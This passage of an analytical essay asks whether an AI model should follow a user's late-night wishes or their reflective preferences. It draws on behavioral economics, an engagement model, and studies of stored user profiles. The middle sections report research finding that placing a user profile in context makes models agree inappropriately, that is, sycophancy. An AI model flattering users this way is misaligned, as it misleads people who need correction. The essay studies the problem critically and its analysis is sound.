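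The rule also considers only choices, so it ignores the person's morning wish about last night until they act on that preference, for example by switching on a setting at noon that makes the assistant refuse after midnight. If they then ask for stories at 1 a.m., the two choices conflict.

Whether these two choices conflict depends on what a designer treats as irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel call a feature of the situation an ancillary condition if it may affect a choice but should not affect how an outside planner evaluates the options. Their examples include the time of the choice and which option is the default. Hunger is not an ancillary condition, because food is worth more to a hungry person. If loneliness at night likewise makes the stories worth more to the person, the noon setting is little evidence of what they need when lonely, and the assistant should tell the stories. If the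 late hour merely weakens the person's resolve, the two choices concern the same thing and contradict each other.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a condition as part of the option if it would stay the same when somebody else made the decision, as a car's color would. Loneliness passes this test, because the stories would comfort a lonely person no matter who decided to tell them. Being the one who decides at 1 a.m. fails it. But the night request usually involves both conditions, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts will draw the line in different places. An assistant's developer draws this line, usually without telling the user.

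Asking the person which of their choices should count doesn't solve this, because they have to answer at a particular time. The decision about whether to honor tonight's choice must come before that choice, when the stories are as distant as they were at noon, so it can't be neutral between the noon and night preferences.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood the options, as American visitors to Britain do when they look only to the left before stepping into the road. This rule applies to some late-night phone use. One of Ahmed and colleagues' participants opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had passed. A designer could discount her choice to continue as a mistake about time. Another participant knew what was happening and kept scrolling, so a designer could not discount that choice for the same reason.

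### Serving what the person endorses on reflection

Another answer is to set w to 0 and follow the morning profile even at night. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show what can go wrong when a platform does the opposite and learns only from behavior. In their model, each user has an impulsive system 1 and a considered system 2. After each item, such as a story, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, system 1 still takes the next item with probability p, the way people keep eating potato chips. If an item is worth v on average while interest lasts, and the user's time is worth W per item, then

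average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

value to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Average length | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
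| Even harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average session from four stories to seven, but one improves the user's evening and the other nearly ruins it, so a platform can't tell them apart by session length. If the platform can change only p, it maximizes session length by choosing the value in the last row, where the visit is worth nothing. Any further increase in p makes the user quit altogether.

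The platform in the model tries to make users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people's choices reflect what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking that assumption by surveying users about their satisfaction or suggesting that they take breaks. If many users leave when a break gives them a chance to decide with system 2, they were probably staying on impulse.

The priority of the considered preference is an assumption built into the model, so the model is not evidence for it. The model also doesn't support refusing the night request. In the third row, the person wants four stories and gets seven, but the visit is still worth 1 point on average. Refusing would lose that point, whereas stopping after the wanted stories would raise the value to 4. An assistant might achieve this without overruling anyone by asking "Another one?" after each story.

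Serving reflective preferences also requires someone to choose when the person reflects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports what happened, judged by their preferences at a final time T, so the result depends on T. The person may regret the stories at breakfast, but a year later they may be grateful for company during a bad month. If people construct preferences when someone asks, they also construct the ones they report at breakfast.

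People may also misremember why they wanted something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, although it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required correlated with those choices at about 0.6, but participants ranked it lower. This is a reason to distrust people's explanations of their preferences, but it is weaker evidence against a plain report such as "I wish I had gone to bed".

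### Agreeing with the active profile

A profile may contain a person's opinions as well as their tastes. If the night profile records a belief that five hours of sleep is plenty, the assistant may agree when the person uses that belief to justify another story. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of such sycophancy, which they define as agreement when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

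Human preference data was a weak source of inappropriate agreement. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The researchers then trained a small model using AI judges instructed to emphasize or suppress values such as supportiveness. Emphasizing the value raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, but the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect.

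Personalization had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. This is a problem for mixtures of profiles, because a good router retrieves the profile that matches the user at that moment, which can make inappropriate agreement more likely.

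That study used synthetic users and questions written to invite agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to test how models gave personal advice. Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1, so the effect is not inevitable. A developer can reduce the risk by letting a profile influence a response's length, tone and choice of material, but not its judgment of whether a claim is true.

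### What users think of inferred profiles

Stored profiles can also carry information from one part of life into another, which *PersistBench* (2026) calls cross-domain leakage. An assistant that has learned about someone's sleepless nights might mention them while helping with a job application. Such leakage can apply a preference in the wrong place and also reveal something the person wanted to keep separate.

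In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their own conversations. Participants were mostly curious and comfortable (average comfort was 4 out of 5), but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences they found both intrusive and surprising.

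Accuracy alone did not make an inference acceptable. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but didn't consider 23 of them useful for the system to know. Twelve participants objected to inferences that crossed between parts of their lives. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters.

Others objected when the tool turned a single request into a lasting trait. The same mistake could keep the assistant using an old profile for the person in the example. After a few bad weeks, the assistant might start offering stories every night, and each acceptance would look like further evidence that the person wants them.

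Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict the use of accurate ones, and let some expire when a task was over. Their comfort also depended on who would use an inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. The sample was small, mostly young and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they may differ from what ChatGPT infers.

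### How a user can correct the system

Readable profiles suit these wishes best. A user can find the line "likes distraction at night", see which messages it came from, and delete it or give it an expiry date. But editing the text helps only if the assistant follows it, and models often apply a stored preference where it doesn't belong. Edits also raise the same conflict between night and morning. If they take effect immediately, the person can delete the noon rule at 1 a.m., but a designer who delays them until the next day is siding with the morning profile.

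Users cannot directly dispute a hidden vector, such as the one VRF estimates for each user, because it contains no written statements about them. They can only make more choices and hope that the vector changes. Under VRF's merging rule, if 20 requests for stories each count as +1 with equal variance, it takes 20 opposite choices to bring the average back to zero. Developers could let users reset the vector or remove old choices and recompute it, but users still could not check what it implies about them. Monteiro and colleagues' participants judged only inferences written in words, so their comfort with those is not evidence that users would be comfortable with vectors.

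Asking the user which preference to follow lets them correct the assistant without relying on a stored record, but their answer will reflect whichever profile is active at the time. The same person will ask for the story at 1 a.m. and for a refusal at noon. An assistant could ask for a rule at noon, remind the person of it at night, and let them overrule it. The person would then be aware of both preferences when choosing, although the night profile would still determine the final choice.
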